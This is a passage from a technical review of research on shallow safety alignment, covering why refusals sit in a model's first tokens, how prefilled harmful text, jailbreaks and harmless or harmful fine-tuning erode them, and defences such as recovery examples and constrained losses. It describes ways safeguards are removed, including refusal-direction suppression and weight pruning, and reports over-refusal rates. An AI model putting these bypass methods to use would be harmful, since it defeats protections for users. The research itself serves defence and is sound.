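Later tokens in a refusal also change the model less during training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to each successive token of 256 refusals. It rose steeply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. The more probable a token already is, the smaller the update it produces, so training mainly changes the probabilities of the tokens that start the refusal.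 Their proof that the later updates nearly vanish assumes that the model gives each token a probability close to 1. At 0.5, the later tokens still provide a reduced training signal, but it only trains the model to continue refusals it has already begun.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a different limitation, because it trains on responses that the model writes itself. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, and so hardly ever gets a penalty for continuing one. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned this into a theorem. Let h_t be the expected harmfulness of the finished response, given its first t tokens. The training signal at position t is

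signal at t = covariance of h_t with the gradient of ln P(token t)

If every token at a position leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and safety training doesn't favor one token over another. Young calls the last position that affects harm the "harm horizon" and proves that RLHF gives no signal beyond it.

Suppose a model begins half its responses with "Sure" and half with "Sorry", and that every "Sure" response is harmful and every "Sorry" response is safe. The first token then fully determines whether a response is harmful. Now suppose only 80% of the "Sure" responses are harmful, because some trail off into useless advice. The total variance in harm is 0.24, of which the first token accounts for 0.16 and the later tokens for 0.08. If training then reduces "Sure" openings from one in two to one in a thousand, the variance from later tokens falls from 0.08 to 0.00016.

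Young concludes that deep alignment needs a different training objective, and that better optimisation or more data won't produce it. Under the theorem's assumptions, this holds for more data of the same kind. Extra examples can still make a model open with a refusal on a wider range of requests, which would make refusals more reliable but no deeper. This may be why the ASR on jailbreak prompts kept falling up to 63,094 preference pairs in the experiment by Guan and colleagues.

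Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a partial exception, because each training pair includes a harmful answer and the loss lowers the probability of that whole answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that DPO still concentrates its updates on early tokens, as SFT and RLHF do. But how developers arrange the data seems to matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the pairs in stages, and measured how far each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, well past the opening, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

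### Examples that turn back

The most direct remedy is to write the missing examples. Qi and colleagues made "safety recovery examples," which start with part of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal. One for the burglary request might read, "First, find an open window I can't help you enter someone else's home." Human writers and the model are both unlikely to produce such text because it isn't natural English.

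They built 256 sets of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and mixed them with ordinary requests x′ and answers y′. The training minimised

0.2 × average of −ln P(r | x, first k tokens of h) + 0.8 × average of −ln P(y′ | x′)

Half the time k was zero, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens were in the context, not the target, so the model learned to write only the refusal. The ordinary answers came from the original model, to preserve its other behaviour.

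After ten passes over the 256 sets, Llama-2's predictions differed from the base model's much further into harmful answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers on four tests.

| Test | Original chat model | After recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised jailbreak text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
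| Worst of many responses sampled at different settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement was smallest on the optimised jailbreaks, which resemble the training examples least. Usefulness fell slightly. A judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%, though this comparison doesn't measure over-refusal.

Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2's chat model on the same safety data in two ways, as plain refusals and as recovery examples that each began with 50 harmful tokens. When they then supplied 50 tokens of a harmful answer, the model trained on plain refusals continued harmfully in 80.4% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the model trained on recovery examples. Since the requests and the refusals were the same, this is strong evidence that the depth of a refusal depends on what the examples contain, not just on additional safety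 training.

The recovery was still partial. With 100 harmful tokens supplied, twice as many as in training, the rate rose to 20.9%. The model also did worse when harmful text appeared partway through a refusal instead of at the start, giving harmful answers in 18% to 34% of cases. Lyu and colleagues reduced that to 3% to 6% by training on such examples, which suggests that a model learns to recover mainly from situations it was trained on.

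Young's analysis helps explain why recovery gets harder later in a harmful answer. Suppose training penalises the model, at every position, for failing to return to a refusal. Past the harm horizon, the model does best under a penalty of strength β by adding β to the log-odds of returning. If the base model has a 1% chance of returning, a β of 5 raises it to 60%, but the same β raises a 0.01% chance to only 1.5%. A stronger penalty would work better, but it moves the model further from its pretrained predictions and may damage other abilities. Young also points out that breaking off midway can be worse than finishing an answer and adding context.

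A later paper, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), combines training on recovery examples with a second objective that directly lowers the probability of harmful content.

### Holding the first tokens in place

If later training does most of its damage at the opening, a developer could also leave the safety data alone and restrict how far fine-tuning may move the first tokens. Qi and colleagues designed a loss for this:

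loss = −Σ (2 ÷ β_t) × ln σ(β_t × ln(P_new(y_t) ÷ P_aligned(y_t)))

The sum runs over the tokens y_t of the training answer, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P_aligned is the probability the model gave the token before fine-tuning, and P_new is the current one. The constant β_t sets how strict the restriction is at position t. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this loss multiplies the update from each token by

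w_t = 2 ÷ (1 + r^β_t), where r = P_new ÷ P_aligned

At the start of fine-tuning, r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose fine-tuning then makes a token ten times more probable. With β_t = 2, the token's weight drops to 0.02 and its probability almost stops changing. With β_t = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

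The restriction has no effect at r = 1, so the first few updates could break the refusals before it takes hold. To guard against this, a warm-up raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. The table gives Llama-2's ASR after several kinds of fine-tuning. The last column gives results for the model trained on recovery examples and then fine-tuned with the ordinary loss and no warm-up.

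| Later training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Restricted loss, warm-up | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| New, fully obedient identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% | 53.9% |
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

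The restricted loss with a warm-up greatly reduced the ASR after harmful fine-tuning. The warm-up alone didn't help against the 100 harmful examples, though it cut the ASR for the new identity from 79.5% to 44.8%. The restricted loss also needed the warm-up. Without it, the ASR reached 29.1% on the harmful examples and 69.6% on the new identity. With harmless data, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Ten gentle updates at the start cut the ASR after fine-tuning on chat summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, without a new loss or new safety data.

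The choice of tokens also mattered. When Qi and colleagues applied the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, the 100 harmful examples raised the ASR to 86.2%. The strict setting of 2 at every position kept the ASR at 0.5%, but the model could hardly learn its new task and solved 2.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the mixed settings it solved 37.4%, a noticeable drop from ordinary fine-tuning. A Gemma model showed no such drop, solving 63.6% with the mixed settings and 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

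The recovery-trained model's results are more relevant to the question of safety data because its protection came from training examples. It kept its refusals well through harmless fine-tuning but much less well through harmful fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recovery format, because the model also had ten extra passes of safety training, half of it on plain refusals. That extra training may explain some of its durability.

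A company that fine-tunes models for customers can impose the restricted loss, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. The test of harmful fine-tuning was also short, at 25 passes over 100 examples, or at most 50 updates. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences against harmful fine-tuning work early in training but consistently fail when it continues long enough to reach good task accuracy.

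A later method, from *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), chooses which tokens to protect by their content instead of their position. It finds the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models and restricts them more than the others. Across four models fine-tuned on data with up to 10% harmful examples, ASR ended at 6% to 9% on one test and 14% to 30% on another.

### From a trigger word to an explicit decision

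Some researchers have tried to make use of shallow alignment. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the refusals that the chat version of Llama-2-7B gave to 50 harmful requests. Every refusal began with the token "I", followed by "cannot fulfill" in 96% of cases and "apologize" in the other 4%.

Gu and colleagues' defence records the first tokens of a model's refusals, then starts every response with one of them and leaves the model to write the rest. For Llama-2, that token is usually "I". They use a single token because a longer refusal opening interferes with harmless answers, as *ALIGNBEAM* also found. "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help", so the model can still answer or refuse. They report that this made responses to eight kinds of jailbreak much less harmful on four models while largely preserving usefulness.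 If one fairly neutral word can do that, the model must have recognised many of these requests as harmful and needed only a different start to act on it.

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) replaced the trigger word with an explicit decision. Their models first write a line assessing what the user wants, then a line with COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision at the end of a conversation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B this way to resist harmful requests that a user spreads over several messages.

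They then measured per-token divergence between each trained model and the same model given the same instructions but without the extra training. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked around the position of the decision and faded during the reply. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Both models had already been through assistant training, so the divergence shows only what the extra training changed, and Ma and colleagues had switched off Qwen3's own reasoning. They also measured the divergence on ordinary replies by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision, so the peak only marks where a decision would normally come.

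Ma and colleagues' direct interventions are better evidence. When they wrote REFUSE on the decision line, even the untrained models gave safe replies in all 104 test conversations. When they wrote COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer than them. So training had affected the reply as well as the decision. They also forced REFUSE and then supplied the start of a harmful reply. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. Training made Llama considerably more resistant to this but Qwen3 only slightly more, and every model eventually became less safe as the supplied text got longer.

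Explicit decisions came with substantial over-refusal. With the simpler of two rewards, the Llama model's safe replies rose from an average of 59.9% to 90.4% across five sets of multi-message attacks, but its wrong refusals on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%. For Qwen3, safe replies rose from 46.1% to 93.4% and wrong refusals from 7.2% to 26.4%.

### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its answer starts, so the first few tokens of its output may contain no refusal. In that case, position counted from the first token is a poor measure of a refusal's depth. It is more important to find where the model settles on refusing and whether it sticks to that.

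*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe on models' internal activity to estimate a refusal score at each token of their reasoning. In models that did badly on safety tests, the score dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. In the better-aligned Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models, the score dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose. So a model can spend most of its reasoning representing a request as one to refuse and still answer it, which is almost the opposite of the failure in Llama-2.

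One response is to train a model to refuse harmful requests before it starts reasoning, and to reason as usual about harmless ones, as *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) does. This deliberately restores early refusal, and presumably some of its weaknesses.

The other approach is to train on the whole response. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent in the reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving useful advice with a refusal. They report that the divergence stays high through both the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but stays low on general prompts. In Llama-2 and Gemma, by contrast, the divergence spikes early. This difference would be expected when the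 reward depends on text throughout the response.

A high divergence late in a response could just reflect a new style of writing, so it doesn't prove that the model could recover from a harmful start. All positions share the same weights, so training aimed at one position can change the predictions at others as a side effect. Young proves that, beyond the harm horizon, these changes have no relation to harm. Young recommends also testing directly, at several positions, how often a model returns to a refusal after harmful text.

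### Other senses of depth

The first measurements used two models of about 7 billion weights each, Llama 2 and Gemma, which are now old. Parts of the pattern also appear in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are small models too. Only the developer of a closed frontier model can run the same comparison on it, because the comparison needs next-token probabilities from both the released model and its base version. A developer that trains against half-finished harmful answers, or rewards safe reasoning, may well have produced refusals that go deeper.

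Safety training can also look shallow from the output even when the model has information about harm deep into its response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into responses of up to 500 tokens and examined the model's internal activity at that point. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart at the marker as the response got longer, but remained hard to tell apart at the last token the model had written. The model didn't act on the information about harm without a prompt to reassess. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) argues that safety training should therefore target these internal representations as well as more positions in the output.

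Qi and colleagues also mention another meaning of depth, which is how much safety a model keeps when someone adapts it. Their recovery-trained model shows that safety can extend many tokens into a response and still be weakened by fine-tuning. It gave a harmful answer in only 4.5% of cases after 40 tokens of harmful text, but in 55.2% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

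## Where safety training sits in the weights, and why harmless fine-tuning disturbs it

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour only by changing its weights. To explain why a few harmless examples can undo so much safety training, researchers have looked for the weights that refusal depends on and asked why training on ordinary instructions disturbs them.

A model with 8 billion weights is a point in a space of 8 billion dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how the weights change relative to one another, such as one rising by 2 for every 1 that another falls. Training moves the model along such directions. A behaviour depends on few directions if a small move along them changes it a lot, while an equal move along almost any other direction hardly changes it. Activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text, also have directions, and these can carry information about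 the text, such as whether it asks for something harmful.

### Few directions, but shared ones

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusal in each chat model they tested largely to one direction in its activations. Suppressing that direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), reports a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, though these directions share a core.

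In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama-2 chat models for parts that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights fit this description. When they instead split each weight matrix into simple components called ranks, about 2.5% of the ranks did. Removing these parts raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90% and left general ability mostly intact.

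Wei and colleagues froze those weights during fine-tuning as a defence, but this protected the models only against small changes. They suggest that fine-tuning can build new pathways around the frozen weights.

A second difficulty is that the directions in weight space that matter for safety may also matter for much else. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of five base models from those of their aligned versions and took the largest directions of change as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples. The weight changes from harmful training didn't lie inside the candidate subspace any more than those from mathematics training did. Changes inside it had unusually large effects on both harmfulness and mathematical skill.

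They also trained on a mixture in which one-fifth of the data was harmful, then deleted the part of the change that lay inside the subspace. This lowered both harmfulness and mathematics scores. Deleting randomly chosen directions reduced harmfulness about as much but lowered mathematics scores less.

These results are compatible with the 3% figure because Wei and colleagues deliberately left out weights that the model also used to follow ordinary instructions, while Ponkshe and colleagues kept whatever alignment training had changed most. Refusal can depend heavily on a few directions that a customer's fine-tuning also needs, and protecting those directions would then slow the new learning.

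### Measuring sensitivity

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training mostly teaches a model to connect its internal signs of harm to a refusal. They argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this connection without erasing the signs.

Their main tool is the Fisher matrix. Take a harmful request and a refusal, and let g be the gradient of ln P(refusal | request), which lists how fast that log-probability changes as each weight changes. The Fisher matrix is

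F = average of g gᵀ over many requests

For any direction v of length one, vᵀFv is the average of (g · v)², so it measures how strongly a move along v affects the probability of refusing. The largest value over all directions is the sharpness. If a model moves a small distance δ along v, its responses change by about

KL divergence ≈ ½ × (vᵀFv) × δ²

If the sensitivity is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, moving 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 along the first and 0.005 along the second.

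Guo and colleagues computed this matrix separately for blocks of a Llama-3.1-8B model, once using 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and once using 100 science questions paired with correct answers. They measured concentration as the largest sensitivity divided by the sum of the 64 largest. This ratio was 0.491 for safety and 0.271 for science. The gap was wider in the second-to-last layer, where the ratios were 0.718 and 0.223.

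Part of that gap may arise because refusals are worded much more alike than answers to science questions are. Their gradients would then tend to point the same way even if the weights used to detect harm were spread widely through the model.

Extra safety training made the safety sharpness about a hundred times smaller through most of the network. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Sharpness fell further in the middle layers, but rose 11.2-fold in a last-layer matrix that passes results towards the output. In a model trained on science questions, the equivalent rise for those questions was 1.2-fold.

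They interpret the rise as a sign that the refusal pathway has become fragile. Lost refusals could also partly explain it. Less probable responses have larger gradients, so any training that made refusals rarer would tend to raise this measure. But that wouldn't explain why the rise was confined to the last layers.

### The refusal signal after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues converted each layer's activations, taken just before the first word of the answer, into scores for possible next tokens. They then compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word. In the safety-trained model, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

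Guo and colleagues next copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal and compliance, and copying in the other direction removed the safety-trained model's refusal margin. They conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the model computes its next word from the last layer's activations, and replacing them would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage had started.

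A larger study also found that the signal survives, but it doesn't support the focus on the last layer. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. The probes worked as well as before at the end of the user's request in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

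The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the start of the answer. In versions whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, the probes kept a median of 38% of their original separation between harmful and harmless requests at that point, compared with 87% in the other versions. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the ones a model complied with had moved furthest. The two groups of models began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

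The probes' near-perfect scores at the end of the request depended partly on the test set. On requests from unfamiliar sources, versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. But their results fit the routing account well and are hard to reconcile with the idea that harmless fine-tuning simply erases a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

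### From 0% to 67% in 100 examples

Guo and colleagues also compared models with different amounts of safety training. They trained versions of the released assistants Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples, each a harmful prompt paired with a refusal. They trained another Llama version on safety preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO). Then they fine-tuned all the weights of each model on harmless Alpaca data.

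| Model | ASR before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama, DPO | 0% | 66.96% | 67.88% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

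All the models with extra safety training would have scored perfectly on a safety test before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning, the versions with 256 extra examples were less safe than the released models with none. The versions with 10,000 extra examples were always safer than those with 256, including when the fine-tuning data came from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. For Qwen fine-tuned on Alpaca, however, 10,000 extra examples were not clearly better than none.

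For the DPO model, using fifty times as much harmless data raised the attack success rate (ASR) by less than one point. Almost all the damage came with the first 100 examples, which at these settings meant only 25 weight updates.

The fine-tuning settings were harsh enough to damage general ability as well as safety. The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The last column of the table therefore shows results for badly damaged models that few customers would keep. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild next to the loss of safety, which is fair for Qwen after 100 examples but understates the loss for Llama.

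They also tested whether a few unusual examples in the harmless data were responsible. When they fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training, the 256-example Llama model still reached 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for a random 100. Avoiding the most dangerous examples reduces the damage, but most of it occurs without them.

If harmless training only disrupts the routing, restoring refusal should take few safety examples. Ten brought ASR back to 0% after training on the 100 harmless examples, in both model families, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000. A model that could no longer recognize harmful requests would presumably need more.

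The recovery test didn't measure over-refusal. Ten refusals might teach a damaged model to decline anything alarming, much as ten examples did to the reasoning model that Xie and colleagues trained. The knowledge tests that Guo and colleagues used probably wouldn't detect that.

Guo and colleagues restored some safety without further training by starting every answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, this cut ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the 256-example Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the 10,000-example one. Base models also tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so the reduction alone is weak evidence of what safety training left behind. The difference between the two models is stronger evidence, because the one with more safety training was much better at continuing the refusal from the same opening.

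### How an update that starts safe can drift

The routing account doesn't fully explain why harmless fine-tuning disturbs safety. If only a few directions in the weights matter for safety, most harmless training should miss them. If 1,000 of 8 billion directions were sensitive, a random update would have on average one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, answer that updates aren't random and don't keep pointing the same way. Let g now be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and ∇g the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by

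−t g + ½ t² (∇g) g + smaller terms

Even if the first term is orthogonal to every safety direction, meaning it has no component along them, the second term may have one. As the model learns its new task, weight changes that did not reduce the loss at the start can begin to reduce it, and some of those changes may affect safety.

An invented model with two weights shows the effect. Let x be a weight that helps with mathematics and s one that controls refusal, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

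loss = −x − 0.02 x s

At the start, changing s has no effect on the loss, so training moves only x. Once x has grown, increasing s lowers the loss too. After time t, x is about t and s about 0.01 t². If the safety sharpness is 100, the safety loss is

½ × 100 × (0.01 t²)² = 0.005 t⁴

The loss is 0.005 at t = 1, 0.08 at t = 2 and 1.28 at t = 4. Each doubling of training time multiplies it by 16, so a model can look stable for a while and then seem to fail suddenly.

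Springer and colleagues prove a general version, in which alignment loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴. Here λ is the sensitivity in the safety directions and γ is the strength of the coupling, which plays the part of the 0.02 in the example. They need three conditions:

- a few directions account for nearly all of the model's sensitivity on safety;
- the first fine-tuning update almost entirely misses those directions;
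- the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes later updates into them.

The result also applies only early in training, while the weights are still close to their original values, and only to idealised training that takes tiny steps. If the first update already overlaps with the safety directions, the loss grows with t² instead, which is faster at the very beginning.

Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under these conditions. But the third condition assumes the push towards the safety directions, which they couldn't measure because the curvature of a full-sized model takes too much compute to calculate. They also didn't test the fourth-power curve. In their experiments, they confirmed that the Fisher matrix has a few dominant directions, then checked whether the damage tracks the overlap between those directions and the change made by fine-tuning.

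When they trained all the weights, the more damaging datasets generally had more overlap. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 1.11 and rose to 1.38 after training on 100 mathematics problems, to 3.65 after bad medical advice and to 4.51 after openly harmful examples. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. It raised the score to 3.70, but its overlap was not unusually high.

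When they trained only LoRA's small add-ons, the overlap was no longer clearly related to the damage. After this training on the mathematics problems, Llama scored 1.10, no higher than before. Harmless fine-tuning evidently doesn't always erode safety measurably.

A common defence is to find the safety directions once and then block movement along them. This seems to be unreliable because the directions can rotate as the weights change. *SafeAnchor* (2026) updates its estimate of the safety subspace as the model changes, which should help. But if the blocked directions are also useful for the new task, the conflict that Ponkshe and colleagues found would remain.

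### Where the two accounts part

In both accounts, safety is sensitive to movement in a few directions, and harmless data can cause that movement even when none of the examples initially conflict with safety. Springer and colleagues explain how training reaches those directions, without tying the explanation to any particular layer. Guo and colleagues describe what has changed once training reaches them, and why refusals come back so easily.

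They agree less well on sharpness. In the geometry account, the flatter a model is in the safety directions, the less a given movement harms it. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made their model about a hundred times flatter, yet 25 updates still broke it. The formula holds only for small movements, and those updates may have moved the model beyond the formula's range. If so, the fourth-power law may describe only the start of the collapse.

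### The method of later training

The same harmless examples can weaken a model's safety by very different amounts, depending on how it is trained on them. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the released Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples, its ASR was 75.4% after full fine-tuning and 2.4% after LoRA, though the learning rate and batch size also differed. With 5,000 examples, the ASR after LoRA rose to 44.8%.

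The kind of task also affects whether fine-tuning weakens refusal. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA, using 1,600 examples per run. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, while training on mathematics problems weakened it in only one of the seven models and training on medical exam questions in none.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) varied the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA in six ways and tested it with five kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the results for school mathematics, averaged over the jailbreaks and over different amounts of training.

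| Objective | What it changes | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Nothing; the model reproduces the answers | 8.5% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a safe or unsafe label before the prompt | 9.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds open requests for bad behaviour to half the prompts | 10.1% |
| KL-regularised | Penalises moving away from the original model's predictions | 11.5% |
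| DPO | Ranks good answers above rejected ones, including unsafe ones | 9.1% |
| ORPO | Combines SFT with a similar ranking | 6.8% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of training objective matters much more in long runs than in short ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the six objectives were hard to tell apart. In longer runs, the attack success rate (ASR) under one well-known role-play jailbreak rose most steeply with SFT and DPO, and least with ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the one trained with inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

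The averages support that ranking much less. SFT has the second-lowest ASR in the table and the KL penalty has the highest. On the other three subjects (engineering, law and cybersecurity), all six objectives fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, within each other's margins of error. ORPO's lead on mathematics is also hard to credit to the objective alone, because its training pairs included unsafe responses for the model to reject, which in effect gave it safety data during fine-tuning. DPO also received such data but did no better than SFT, so how a method uses the data probably matters too.

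### Two things more safety data could do

More safety examples could simply strengthen the narrow pathway that a model already uses to refuse. Refusals would become more likely and the initial test score would improve, but refusals would still depend on the same few directions. The same harmless fine-tuning would still break them, at best somewhat later, and repeating a small safety set should work about as well as collecting a larger one.

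Alternatively, more data could spread refusal across more directions, so that disturbing a few no longer determines whether the model refuses. The Fisher concentration should then fall as the safety set grows, and Cao and colleagues' probes should keep more of their separation just before the answer. ASR should also rise less after identical fine-tuning in models trained on more safety data, even if all the models started at 0%. Variety would probably matter more than quantity, because thousands of refusals with the same wording produce similar gradients, which are unlikely to spread refusal to new directions.

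Comparing 256 with 10,000 examples gives some support for spreading. Both models were safer after fine-tuning when they had been trained on the larger set, and Llama was much better at continuing a refusal that had already begun. But Guo and colleagues trained on each set for five passes with batches of 20, so a model received about 64 updates on the small set and about 2,500 on the large one. They reported the Fisher concentration only for the baseline model, not for the two safety-trained versions. The extra durability could come from more varied examples or from about forty times as much training.

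## Whether larger safety sets survive later fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues compared only two sizes of safety set, 256 and 10,000 examples. A few other studies trained models on safety sets of several sizes, fine-tuned them all in the same way and measured safety again. Their results conflict. In two of them, models with more safety data usually ended up safer. In a third, models with more safety data started out safer but lost safety faster and ended up less safe than the rest.

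Tests run before fine-tuning help little in judging whether larger safety sets last longer, because the scores level off early. To decide how many safety examples to use, Li and colleagues tried sets of 600 to 1,800. Unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, but only to 0.70% with 1,800. The team used only the 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 sizes in its next round of experiments. That was reasonable for choosing a set size, but the test couldn't show whether 1,800 examples would have made the refusals last longer.

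### Three times as much preference data

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train four copies of the Llama-2-7B base model, each on a different number of preference pairs from a public Anthropic collection. They then trained all four on the same grade-school mathematics problems. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests, with a GPT model as judge.

| Preference pairs | ASR before mathematics training | ASR after |
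|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0% | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0% | 32% |
| 45,000 | 1% | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0% | 15% |

All four models scored practically the same before the later fine-tuning, so the gap afterwards is a difference in durability. Its exact size is uncertain because the paper reports conflicting figures. The text gives 33% for the smallest set instead of 53%, and another table gives 47% for the smallest and 11% for the largest. Even if the right figures are 33% and 15%, the choice of 100 requests is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference between the two middle sets could easily be due to chance.

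The models differed in more than how many safety examples they had seen. Those with larger sets also trained for longer, because each model made three passes through its pairs in batches of 128. That comes to about 530 updates for the smallest set and 1,540 for the largest. Before the mathematics training, a judge also rated the model with the largest set as more helpful, at 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.36 for the model with the smallest set.

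### Stretching the update

Perin and colleagues also looked at what the mathematics training had done to the weights. Like Ponkshe and colleagues, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update, and they called its k largest directions the safety subspace. For any change to the weights, they then calculated

R = length of the part inside the safety subspace ÷ length of the whole change

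Perin and colleagues calculated R for the alignment update and for the total change from the base model after the mathematics training, then divided the second value by the first. With k = 10, this ratio was 0.39 for the smallest safety set and 0.56 for the largest. Models with a higher ratio generally lost less safety. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace.

However, the ratio can fall even if fine-tuning changes nothing in that subspace. Suppose the alignment update has a length of 8 inside the subspace and 6 outside it. Its total length is √(8² + 6²) = 10, so R is 0.8. If fine-tuning adds 9 outside and nothing inside, the total change is 8 inside and 15 outside, with a length of 17. R drops to 8/17, or 0.47, and the ratio is 0.47/0.8, or 0.59, although the safety part is unchanged. If alignment training had moved the model twice as far, to 16 inside and 12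 outside, the same fine-tuning would give a ratio of 0.76. The ratio may therefore mostly reflect how large the alignment update was compared with the later one, and longer alignment training alone could raise it.

Their method, low-rank extrapolation (LoX), makes the safety part of the update larger without any new data or training:

new weights = aligned weights + α × (part of the alignment update inside the subspace)

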